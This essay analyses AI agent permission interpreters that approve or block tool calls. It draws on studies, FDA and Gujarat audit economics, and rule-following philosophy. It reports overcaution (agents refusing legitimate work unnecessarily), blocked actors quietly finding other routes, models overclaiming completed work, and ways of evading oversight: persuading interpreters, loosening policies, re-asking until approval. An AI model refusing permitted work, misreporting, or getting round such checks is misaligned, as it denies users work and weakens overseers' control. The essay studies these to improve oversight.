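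A refusal does less harm if the actor can find a permitted way to continue. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to tell the actor why a call was blocked. They wrote parts of the airline, retail and telecom policies in τ²-bench as code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and had a program check every tool call against them. Five Qwen models of different sizes served as actors. In one version, the actor learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

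| Version | Task success | Blocked calls | Denied actions later carried out properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 72.7% | None | None |
| Block with rule and hint | 70.9% | 719 | 48 of 526 |
| Bare denial | 68.9% | 983 | 34 of 620 |

The loss from bare denials is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but the smaller loss with feedback could be (p = 0.21), and so could the difference in success between the two kinds of refusal (p = 0.13). The evidence is better that feedback helped actors recover, for example by getting the customer's confirmation and trying again (p = 0.02). Even with feedback, the recovery rate was only 9%, but confirmation could not have made many of the denied actions acceptable.

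Refusing with an explanation can even improve results. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) added coded checks to three benchmarks and returned an explanation with each block. With GPT-5 as the actor, the success rate rose from 59% to 72% for an in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% for an assistant handling medical records. On the airline tasks it rose from 68% to 70%, which could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a block stops the actor from finishing the task incorrectly and lets it try again.

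These checks work best on rules precise enough to express in code. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could replace this rule with a check that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That check would be easy to enforce, but it would also block compensation for anyone who asked in a normal sentence.

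Sometimes the policy itself is too restrictive. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let the actors read data but not change it. Attackers who tried to misdirect the actor succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changing data, success on them stayed at about 75%. The checker was applying the rules it had, and a more balanced reading of them would not have prevented the overall drop.

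An actor that interprets its own rules can also refuse too much. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents' failures and gave them to Claude Code as instructions, with no separate interpreter to enforce them. They ran 100 tasks three times each, and every task included one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

The rules reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%, and raised the share of fully successful runs from 21.7% to 35.0%. Human reviewers credited them with 129 safety gains, 100 of which involved no loss of legitimate work. But 55 of the 300 runs lost legitimate work because of the rules, and the share of runs in which the agent refused unnecessarily rose from zero to 19.3%.

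Dai and Wang tested one small model on tasks that all contained a trap, and the reviewers could tell which runs had used the rules. Over-refusal would probably be less common in everyday work. Still, the actor refused too much even though it had the usual incentive to finish the job, which suggests that over-refusal depends more on how developers produce the rules than on who interprets them.

### What drug approval shows about blame

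People do respond to blame, and drug approval is the best-known example. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. Approving a bad drug corresponds to a miss, and rejecting or delaying a good one corresponds to a false block. The victims of a bad drug can often be identified, and newspapers write about them. Patients who die while a good drug awaits approval may never learn that it could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says they are buried in an "invisible graveyard".

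Officials have described the resulting pressure. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, who said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* recounts a former official's story about a supervisor who agreed that a drug was safe and effective but refused to sign the approval, for fear of how a quick decision would look if anything went wrong.

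These accounts come from the agency's critics, and they show that the incentive exists but not how much damage it does. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the damage in 1973 by studying a 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that the law halved the number of new drugs each year without reducing the share that were ineffective. The estimated net cost in preventable sickness and death was $300 million to $400 million a year. However, it is hard to know how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, since the supply of promising discoveries might have declined anyway. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the FDA's accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

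Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, found that the FDA's usual standard for drug trials was too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. By convention, a trial is designed so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. They used data on the harm each disease does to calculate the best limit for that disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, because those patients lose little by trying a drug that fails and a great deal by missing one that works. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%.

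An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease. It also notes that medicine took its conventional figures from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences. The exact percentages depend on how one values each outcome, and patients and drug companies may disagree about that. But the main finding is that one standard for every disease will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

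The same is probably true of an interpreter that uses one threshold for everything from restarting a test server to deleting customer records. The comparison is weaker for blame. A programmer notices a false block immediately and can complain or switch products, while a wrongly deleted branch may go unnoticed for weeks. A company selling a coding agent may therefore feel more pressure to be lenient than strict, which would fit the low block rates of the deployed products. The objection is more serious in customer service, where someone who is wrongly refused may give up and the company may never find out.

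### When users switch the checks off

Too many interruptions can make a system less safe, because users find ways around them. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to skip some permission prompts, and almost all of them had written broad ones. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were practically equivalent, such as one allowing any Python program. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

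Trębacz and colleagues found a similar pattern among OpenAI's own staff, a sizeable minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One person had given Codex standing permission to launch another Codex session with no restrictions.

All these users were reacting to requests for approval, which interrupt people even when the answer is yes, and not to an interpreter's refusals. The figures show how people respond to friction, but we can't use them to estimate how many false blocks it takes before someone turns an interpreter off.

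A stricter interpreter can catch fewer dangerous actions overall if users disable it more often. Suppose a strict interpreter catches 95% of dangerous actions when it is on, but users disable it for 30% of their work. It then catches 66.5% overall. A more lenient interpreter catches only 83% when it is on, but if users disable it for just 5% of their work, it catches about 79% overall. The strict interpreter is safer only if users disable it for less than about 17% of their work, and that threshold is too high if they turn it off for their riskiest jobs.

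Auto mode makes evasion harder because it suspends such broad rules. But a user who wants to take an action covered by a hard denial, such as sending secrets outside the company, has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. This is reasonable for rare actions, though a user who leaves auto mode for one command and forgets to switch back loses the interpreter's protection for later actions too.

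### Making refusals cost something

Giving reasons takes little extra work, and LeanGuard's results suggest that it helps. The interpreter can also suggest what would be acceptable. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes an interpreter with a verdict between "proceed" and "refuse". This verdict sends the action back with advice, and the interpreter then checks the revised version. Sankar and colleagues used software to search for permitted alternatives to calls that the checker had blocked because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. It found one for 88 of 252 calls, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The search ran after the tasks had finished, so the actors could not use the suggestions.

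Developers should also measure false blocks, which is easier than measuring misses. In the example of 10,000 actions, a person could check all 48 blocks in an afternoon, but would have to look through 9,952 permitted actions to find the two dangerous ones. The FDA can't easily observe what a rejected drug would have done for patients, but developers can often ask the user whether they wanted the action that the agent's interpreter blocked.

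The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct. The software company Gusto found that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions included a refusal, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the interpreter was useful and didn't slow legitimate tasks. But if each session had 26 reviewed actions and the false positive rate were 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal even if nobody ever attempted anything dangerous.

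Measuring both errors also shows which changes help. When Yang and colleagues gave interpreters the results of earlier tool calls and current facts about the target, the false positive rate fell from 25% to 16%, but the miss rate stayed at about 59%. Spelling out what the user had authorised helped much more, cutting the three coding products' false positive rates from a range of 10% to 42% down to 2% or 3%. Many wrong refusals come from missing information, so changing incentives would not prevent them.

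Appeals let the person harmed by a wrong refusal report it. If the user can overturn a block, and the developer records how often that happens, *R* enters the data used to improve the interpreter. But the record will be incomplete, because a blocked actor often finds another route without telling anyone, and the user may never learn that the result took longer or came out worse. Developers therefore need to check a random sample of blocks as well as the ones users dispute.

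The remaining remedy is to have someone other than the interpreter decide how bad each kind of harm is compared with a delay. The employer or user, who bears the losses from both, could make that decision, and code could apply the resulting threshold to the interpreter's estimate, as in Kudum and colleagues' experiment. Some companies already do a rough version of this. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and teams working on core intellectual property adjusted how permissive the interpreter was.

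Very low thresholds would require more precision than models have. If losing a production database is a thousand times worse than a delay, the threshold is 0.1%. An interpreter whose estimates move by several percentage points when the wording changes can't reliably tell whether an action is above or below that.

Asking the user can help in such cases. Suppose a question carries a loss of *Q* and the user always answers correctly. Asking then has a lower expected loss than allowing when *p* is above *Q* ÷ *H*, and a lower expected loss than blocking when *p* is below 1 − *Q* ÷ *R*. If the loss is 1 for a question, 5 for a wrong refusal and 50 for a harm, the interpreter should allow actions with a risk below 2%, block those above 80% and ask about everything in between. If it could only allow or block, it would have to block everything above 9.1%. The risk of "clean up old branches" might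 be anywhere between 10% and 60%, so the interpreter would ask a short question instead of refusing. But asking works over such a wide range only if users read what they are asked, and in Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

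## Can the interpreter be captured?

An interpreter designed to avoid blame will refuse too much, but anyone who wants the action to go ahead has a reason to push it to permit too much. The interpreter is captured if its readings come to serve the actor, a user waiting for the result, the company that sells the product, or anyone else it was meant to be independent of.

A captured interpreter's mistakes keep favouring the same party, unlike honest errors. For example, an interpreter that confuses two similar branch names will block some permitted deletions and allow some forbidden ones, regardless of who benefits. Capture can therefore be detected from a pattern of verdicts, but not from a single one. Capture also differs from an outside attack, in which someone with no legitimate part in the work tries to deceive or disable the interpreter.

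The interpreter can be captured in three main ways. The actor may persuade it, the people who write the policy or pay for the system may prefer fewer refusals, and the party seeking approval may choose among interpreters or keep asking until one agrees.

### Persuasion by the actor

An actor can't bribe a model interpreter, but it can try to sway it with explanations, and a good interpreter has to consider some of them. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, describe the same tension in courts, where a judge should be open to changing their mind but shouldn't always side with the more convincing advocate. To test how much the advocate's skill matters, they took 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed and gave language models acting as judges arguments from stronger and weaker advocates on each side. If the verdict changes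 with the advocate while the facts stay the same, the change is due to the advocacy. These judges at least heard from both sides, whereas an interpreter normally hears only from the actor.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 models to score mathematical solutions that contained errors, with and without persuasive remarks. The remarks left the mathematics unchanged, so they should not have affected the scores, but all 14 models were susceptible. Across 24 combinations of four judges and six sets of problems, appeals to consistency with earlier verdicts raised the score in 22, by 3.55% on average where they worked. Appeals to expert authority worked in 18 combinations (2.49%) and flattery in 16 (1.21%). Appeals to pity mostly failed. Instructing the judges to resist persuasion helped only partly.

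These effects are small. On one set of problems, the appeal to consistency raised the average score that Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger judges, gave to wrong solutions from 3.51 to 3.69 out of 5. The judge's failure to penalise errors even without persuasion was the bigger problem, although partly correct work may deserve some credit. A shift of this size would change an interpreter's verdict only on actions close to its blocking threshold. But open-textured rules produce many such actions, and Suttle and Lillis cite earlier evidence that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on factual ones.

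It is less clear whether better models resist persuasion. Hwang and colleagues found that size made little difference, while earlier work that Suttle and Lillis cite found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. The judges in the 2025 study are also much less capable than the models companies now use as interpreters.

An actor can capture the interpreter without intending to. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text, keeping the image, question and answer fixed. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. An actor that sincerely describes its plan in plausible terms may therefore be as hard to judge as one that is trying to win approval. Removing the actor's prose from the interpreter's input, as Anthropic does, prevents much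 of this influence, but the interpreter also loses context, as discussed earlier.

### Whoever writes the policy

An interpreter can apply its policy faithfully and still serve the wrong party if that party wrote the policy. In the classic version of this argument about government, *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) holds that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, weight limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

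Stigler attributes such results to the way democracies decide. Voters can't vote on every rule, so they leave the details to representatives with wide discretion, and a small group with a lot at stake can obtain rules that a fully informed public would reject. The claim is too strong as a general law. Truck limits were also looser where roads were better, as one would expect from a regulator trying to protect the roads. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five main weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now identify it with the idea.

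The argument about who has most at stake applies well to AI agents. A programmer who is annoyed by false blocks can usually change the settings. A colleague whose branch disappears, or a customer whose data leaks, is harmed by a miss but has no access to those settings. The documentation for Claude Code and Codex shows how much an individual developer can change.

| Rule the interpreter applies | Who writes it | Can a developer weaken it? |
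|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, employer's hard denial | Employer | No |
| Claude Code, employer's soft denial | Employer | Yes, by adding an exception |
| Claude Code, built-in rules | Anthropic | Yes, by replacing the list |
| Codex, employer's policy | Employer | No, it takes precedence over the developer's |
| Codex, default policy where the employer has set none | OpenAI | Yes, by writing a local policy |

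The second row could surprise an employer. Anthropic warns that the combined rules are "not a hard policy boundary", because a developer's exception can override an organisation's soft denial. The third row is easy to trigger by accident. If a developer writes a personal list of rules and leaves out the marker that keeps the defaults, they discard every built-in rule of that type, including the ones on force-pushes and production deployments. The interpreter does ignore rules in a project's own settings files, since otherwise any contributor to a shared project could add exceptions for everyone who used it.

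Claude Code also helps to write the policy. If the interpreter has blocked several actions and the user has not described any trusted infrastructure, the software offers to "teach" it about the user's environment. It then drafts entries from the project's files and from the servers and commands that appeared in the actor's recent sessions. The user must accept or reject the whole draft before editing single entries. This is sensible when blocks result from missing context. But the draft could include places where the actor has worked and shouldn't have, and a user may not read it closely after several blocked actions. Another command reviews custom rules and flags those that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false positives. Anthropic's description doesn't mention flagging rules that are too lenient.

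Vendors' preferences are visible too. Gomes and McPeak compare the share of Cursor chats with an interruption, about 7%, with the roughly 40% of actions that some business customers had previously seen blocked, although the two figures count different things. They describe rare interruptions as the behaviour they wanted. That is a reasonable aim, but a captured interpreter would also rarely interrupt people. For customers who face too many reviews, OpenAI gives the better advice of adjusting the sandbox so that routine actions don't need review, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

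### What it costs to keep a supervisor honest

In Jean Tirole's 1986 economic model, a principal who can't observe an agent directly hires a supervisor who sometimes can. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. The agent will pay to keep damaging evidence hidden, so the supervisor will report honestly only if the reward for revealing the evidence is at least as large as what the agent would offer for hiding it.

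Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, give a version that is easy to calculate. The supervisor earns a wage *w* and loses it if the principal discovers a false report, which happens with probability *q*. Hiding evidence therefore costs the supervisor *q* × *w* on average. If *B* is the most the agent would offer, the report stays honest when

*q* × *w* ≥ *B*

Suppose a factory saves $10,000 by dumping waste and faces a $20,000 penalty if the inspector reports it. The principal discovers 20% of false reports. Once the factory has dumped the waste, it would pay up to $20,000 to avoid the penalty, so keeping the inspector honest would require a wage of $100,000. Preventing the dumping requires a wage of only $50,000, because the bribe only has to use up the $10,000 the factory saves. If the principal discovered 40% of false reports, both wages would halve.

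Secrecy can reduce the cost further. Suppose the principal secretly pays half of the inspectors $50,000 and the rest nothing. A factory that offers enough to satisfy every inspector spends its entire saving. One that offers a token bribe has a 50% chance of the $20,000 penalty, which also cancels the saving. The average wage is only $25,000, and the best spread of wages lowers it to about $15,300. This works only if inspectors can't prove to factories what they earn. Ortner and Chassang also show that random wages can backfire when inspectors already differ in how reluctant they are to lie and factories can't observe those differences.

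A model has no wage to lose, so this part of the theory applies mainly to the people and companies behind it, such as an outside firm that a vendor pays to certify its interpreter. The role of *q* carries over more directly. The more someone gains from a lenient reading, the more likely it must be that someone else will check it and that a false reading will have consequences.

### Supervisors who can be threatened

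Threats are a danger as well as bribes. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) analyse a corrupt official who threatens to punish a subordinate for reporting the corruption. The head office receives the subordinate's report in private, but the official can see whether an investigation follows.

If the head office investigates every official whom a subordinate accuses and nobody else, an investigation reveals who made the accusation. The official can then keep the subordinate silent by threatening severe retaliation, and never has to carry out the threat. The head office sees no complaints and may conclude that there is no corruption. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give eBay as a similar case. In one analysis, 99.1% of the feedback that users left was positive, which they attribute to fear of retaliation.

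The remedy is to investigate some officials whom nobody has accused, so that an investigation no longer identifies the accuser. In the paper's numerical example, a corrupt official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if investigated. Retaliating also hurts the official, who would have to do it even after some investigations that the subordinate did not cause. With the other payoffs in the example, intimidation is worthwhile only if an accusation makes an investigation more than about 9.7 times as likely. The best policy is to investigate half of the accused officials and about 5% of the others. A corrupt official then expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5, which equals the gain from corruption. Investigating every accused official would require investigating about 10% of the others to give accusers the same protection.

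Nobody can frighten a model in this way, but colleagues can put pressure on the engineer who keeps its policy strict. In current products, it is clear that every block comes from the interpreter, so an annoyed team knows which rule to loosen. Adding random blocks to disguise the real ones would waste a lot of work. A company could instead have people review a random sample of agent sessions, including sessions that nobody has complained about, so that a review doesn't reveal that a colleague raised a concern.

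### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the second and third routes comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a field experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to submit an annual audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Safeguards included a rule that an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

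The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, four things changed:

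1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

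| Measure | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The first two rows show how capture appears in data. The auditors' readings piled up just inside the limit, where they would attract the least attention, whereas honest mistakes would have scattered them on both sides of the true values. The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance but did not eliminate the pile-up.

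Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the reformed plants. The improvement therefore came mainly from the arrangements rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

Auditors at reformed plants reported pollution readings 0.10 to 0.13 standard deviations higher than auditors elsewhere, but a survey about six months after the last audits found true emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also contribute to the estimated reduction, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The direction of these changes still matters when judging an interpreter by its statistics, because a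 rise in reported violations may mean that reporting has become more honest.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks alone, for instance, would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be rehired.

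Most coding agents resemble the old system because one company sells the actor and the interpreter together, and the customer who wants the work done chooses the product. The resemblance is weaker where the customer could also be the victim. A company that uses an interpreter to protect its own database wants accurate verdicts, whereas the plants in Gujarat wanted false ones. The resemblance is strongest where the rules protect someone else, as when an airline's agent decides whether a passenger is owed a refund.

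### Asking again until the answer is yes

A plant in Gujarat could look for an auditor who would agree with it. An AI agent may not need a second interpreter, because the same one can give a different answer the next time. The agent can ask again after each refusal, until an approval lets the action run and settles the matter. Repeated requests therefore turn random inconsistency into leniency, even if the interpreter has no bias.

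Several studies have measured this inconsistency in models that judge other models' answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two answers to each of 500 prompts, with randomness set to the minimum. Repeating the identical test changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. A stable published error rate therefore does not show that a vendor's interpreter gives stable verdicts in individual cases.

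The inconsistency is concentrated in hard cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge compared answers to 50 prompts ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts, but on the other ten its verdicts conflicted in about a third of repeat comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern in two smaller models, whose verdicts changed about 14% of the time on average but only 4% to 6% on the median question.

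Stronger models may be more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete pieces of agent work eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them. Most of its disagreements concerned the fine distinction between claiming to have finished the work and merely failing to mention the gap. None of these four studies tested permission decisions, but Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same forbidden actions to Claude Code's interpreter and found that its verdicts varied too.

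Suppose an interpreter reviews 100 forbidden actions. It always blocks 90 of them, but has a 40% chance of allowing each of the other ten every time the actor asks. If the actor asks once for each action, about four get through. If it asks up to five times, about nine do. If every action instead had a 4% chance of approval, five requests would let through about 18. Fewer forbidden actions therefore get through on repeated requests when the inconsistency is concentrated in a few of them, but those are the actions on which the policy is least clear.

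Taking a majority of three verdicts at each request would hardly help, since almost nine of the ten unstable actions would still get through in five attempts. It is more effective for the software to record a refusal and return it whenever the actor proposes the same action, until something relevant changes. A new message from the user should count as a change, but a reworded request should not. For a one-off action that the user did intend, Claude Code's documentation recommends sending such a message to state the intention, then letting the actor retry. Mistaken refusals would also last, so the user needs a way to appeal.

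### Is a captured interpreter better than none?

Defenders of separation can accept all of this and reply that an actor judging itself is worse, because it has a stake in every verdict from the start. An interpreter that sometimes gives in to a good argument will still stop some actions that the actor would have allowed itself. The evidence on AI systems mostly supports this. Persuasive remarks raised scores by a few per cent, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that models' leniency towards their own work made some unsafe approvals five times as likely. These figures measure different things, but the second distortion is much larger.

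The reply fails if capture is nearly complete. Gujarat's regulator considered the old audits too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review, so the plants were paying for reports that did almost nothing to control pollution. If the actor's user can rewrite the interpreter's policy after every refusal, the interpreter could be similarly ineffective, adding delay and cost to decisions the user has already made.

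A partly captured interpreter can also leave an employer worse off than having none if people rely on it too much. Suppose an actor on its own would carry out 50 forbidden actions a month, and the interpreter stops 20 of them, leaving 30. If the employer then feels safe enough to give the actor access to more systems, and forbidden proposals double to 100, the interpreter stops 40 and 60 get through, which is 10 more than before there was an interpreter. The benefit disappears once forbidden proposals rise by two-thirds. An employer can avoid this by giving the actor only the access it would have had without an interpreter, at least until an independent check has shown how many forbidden actions the interpreter stops.

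## Who interprets the interpreter's own rules?

Even an interpreter that nobody has captured must interpret its own policy. If the rule is "no deletion without authorisation" and the request is to "clean up old branches", the interpreter must decide whether the request counts as authorisation. The developer can add a rule that a vague request does not authorise an irreversible act, but then the interpreter must decide which requests are vague and which acts are irreversible. "Old" is surely vague, and "older than 90 days" may be too, because a branch's age could run from its creation or from its last change. It is also unclear whether a deletion is irreversible if the server keeps a copy for a month. If the developer defines a vague request as one with several reasonable readings, somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable.

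Every answer to the question of what a rule means is another rule, in words that leave some cases open. This interpretive regress seems to be a problem for a design meant to have somebody settle what the rules mean. It would arise even if the interpreter were perfectly honest, so it differs from the worry that every overseer needs an overseer.

Claude Code's interpreter already has rules for reading rules. Users and employers can edit its lists of trusted places, forbidden actions and exceptions, but Anthropic writes the part of the prompt that explains how to interpret actions and user consent, and that part is the same for everyone. Under those rules, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction, several commands joined together count as one action, and whatever the actor chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The prompt also has the interpreter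 check the forbidden actions first, then the exceptions, then what the user intended.

These rules settle many cases but raise new questions. Anthropic takes them to mean that "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete, which leaves open how many branches make a batch. An interpreter that looked only at the number of branches would let an agent delete a single branch that belonged to a colleague, as Claude Code's interpreter tended to do in tests by Ji et al.

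### Why another rule may not be enough

Philosophers have made arguments like this since at least the eighteenth century. The arguments are easy to confuse, but each is about a different thing that an extra rule can't supply.

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argues that general instructions for deciding whether a case falls under a rule would themselves be rules, and applying them would again take judgement. He concludes that judgement is a talent that can be exercised but not taught. Allison (2001) explains in *Kant's Theory of Taste* that a person must at some level simply be able to see whether the case fits. Kant exempts a few fundamental concepts, such as cause, whose instances philosophy can supposedly specify in advance, but the exemption does not cover a concept like "old branch".

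Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) describes a gap that remains even after we have matched the case to the rule. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but not that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles writes down a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs yet another premise, and by the end his notebook contains a thousand and one steps. An interpreter could likewise accept that vague requests don't authorise irreversible deletions, that this request is vague and that this deletion is irreversible, and still let the command run. Adding "if all of that is true, block the command" only gives the interpreter another premise to accept, and it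 has already failed to act on the ones it accepts.

Models sometimes fail at this last step. In Kudum and colleagues' code-review experiment, reviewers that had a threshold and their own risk estimate sometimes made a decision that didn't follow from these.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle extends the point from inference to action in general. He rejects the idea that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers the right rule. People can also consider rules badly, since they may pick an irrelevant one or misjudge how much it matters. If considering a rule intelligently required considering another rule first, the same requirement would apply to that earlier step, and so on without end. Claude Code's reasoning stage is useful, but its reasoning can be poor, and a further stage that planned the reasoning could be poor too.

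Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a more radical doubt, about whether the rule fixes an answer at all. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series "add 2". The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely replies that the series continues in the same way. The teacher can explain the instruction, but the pupil can take the explanation in an unexpected way too. In section 201, Wittgenstein states the paradox that a rule determines no action, because any action can be made to fit it.

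Saul Kripke turned this passage into a sceptical argument in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past sums fit both operations. If you reply that you had a general method in mind, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the method. Even if you could consult every fact about your past mind and behaviour, the sceptic claims, none of them would make it true that you meant plus.

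A developer's test results can also fit more than one rule. An interpreter's verdicts on 10,000 test cases may all fit "no deletion without authorisation", but they may equally fit a rule that gives the same verdicts for every tool in the test and a different verdict for the next tool.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes the more modest claim that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty about what a rule covers but can't remove it. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates. Lawyers handle such doubts with canons of interpretation, which are general maxims for reading legal texts. But the canons are also general rules, so their terms need interpreting too.

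Kripke's sceptic doubts even that a rule banning vehicles from a park applies to a car. Hart thinks the car is a clear case and that the regress affects only borderline cases. Someone who builds an interpreter should worry much more about Hart's version of the problem, since no engineering decision depends on refuting the sceptic.

### When a regress is harmless

An endless series can be harmless. Every whole number has a successor, for example, and this causes no problem for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates a problematic series with a bag of sugar that Anne borrowed from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, and so on without end. Each loan explains how one person got the sugar, but nothing explains why there is any sugar in the chain.

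Philosophers disagree about how serious this regress is. According to the entry, Ricki Bliss thinks such a regress is harmless if we only want to explain each member, but vicious (meaning that it defeats the explanation) if we want to know why there are any members at all.

The interpretive regress is vicious if an interpreter must interpret a further rule before it can apply any rule, because it would then never reach a verdict. The regress is also vicious as a theory of meaning, because a chain in which each interpretation gets its meaning from the next doesn't explain how words mean anything.

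The regress is harmless if the interpreter can apply most rules directly and needs a further rule only when there is a real doubt. It can leave a branch alone without first answering every question someone could ask about what "reasonable" means. The developer can stop adding definitions when the remaining doubts are so rare, or the resulting mistakes so minor, that another sentence isn't worth adding.

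That depends on each addition leaving less doubt than before. Carroll's dialogue opens with a joke on this point. Achilles has caught the Tortoise despite an infinite series of distances to cover, because the distances kept shrinking, and the Tortoise asks what would have happened if they had kept growing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are unclear under a policy, and each new rule settles 80% of those still unclear. After three rules, fewer than one unclear action remains. But if a rule settles 80 of the 100 and its wording makes 90 previously clear actions unclear, the policy is worse than before, with 110 unclear actions. Anthropic's failed attempts to reword its prompt on consent may be an example.

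### Where interpretation can stop

Wittgenstein replies that the paradox rests on the mistaken assumption that we must interpret a rule before we can follow it. He writes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. Walkers can follow a signpost without a theory of which way it points because they grew up with the custom of using signposts. On this view, the word "interpretation" is better kept for replacing one wording of a rule with another, as we do when someone is actually in doubt. Kant's "talent" plays a similar part, although Wittgenstein puts more weight on training and shared custom.

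The reply explains how a person can start following a rule without a further rule for interpreting it. It is less useful when two people with the same training apply the rule differently, as two experienced programmers might with a rule about "old branches".

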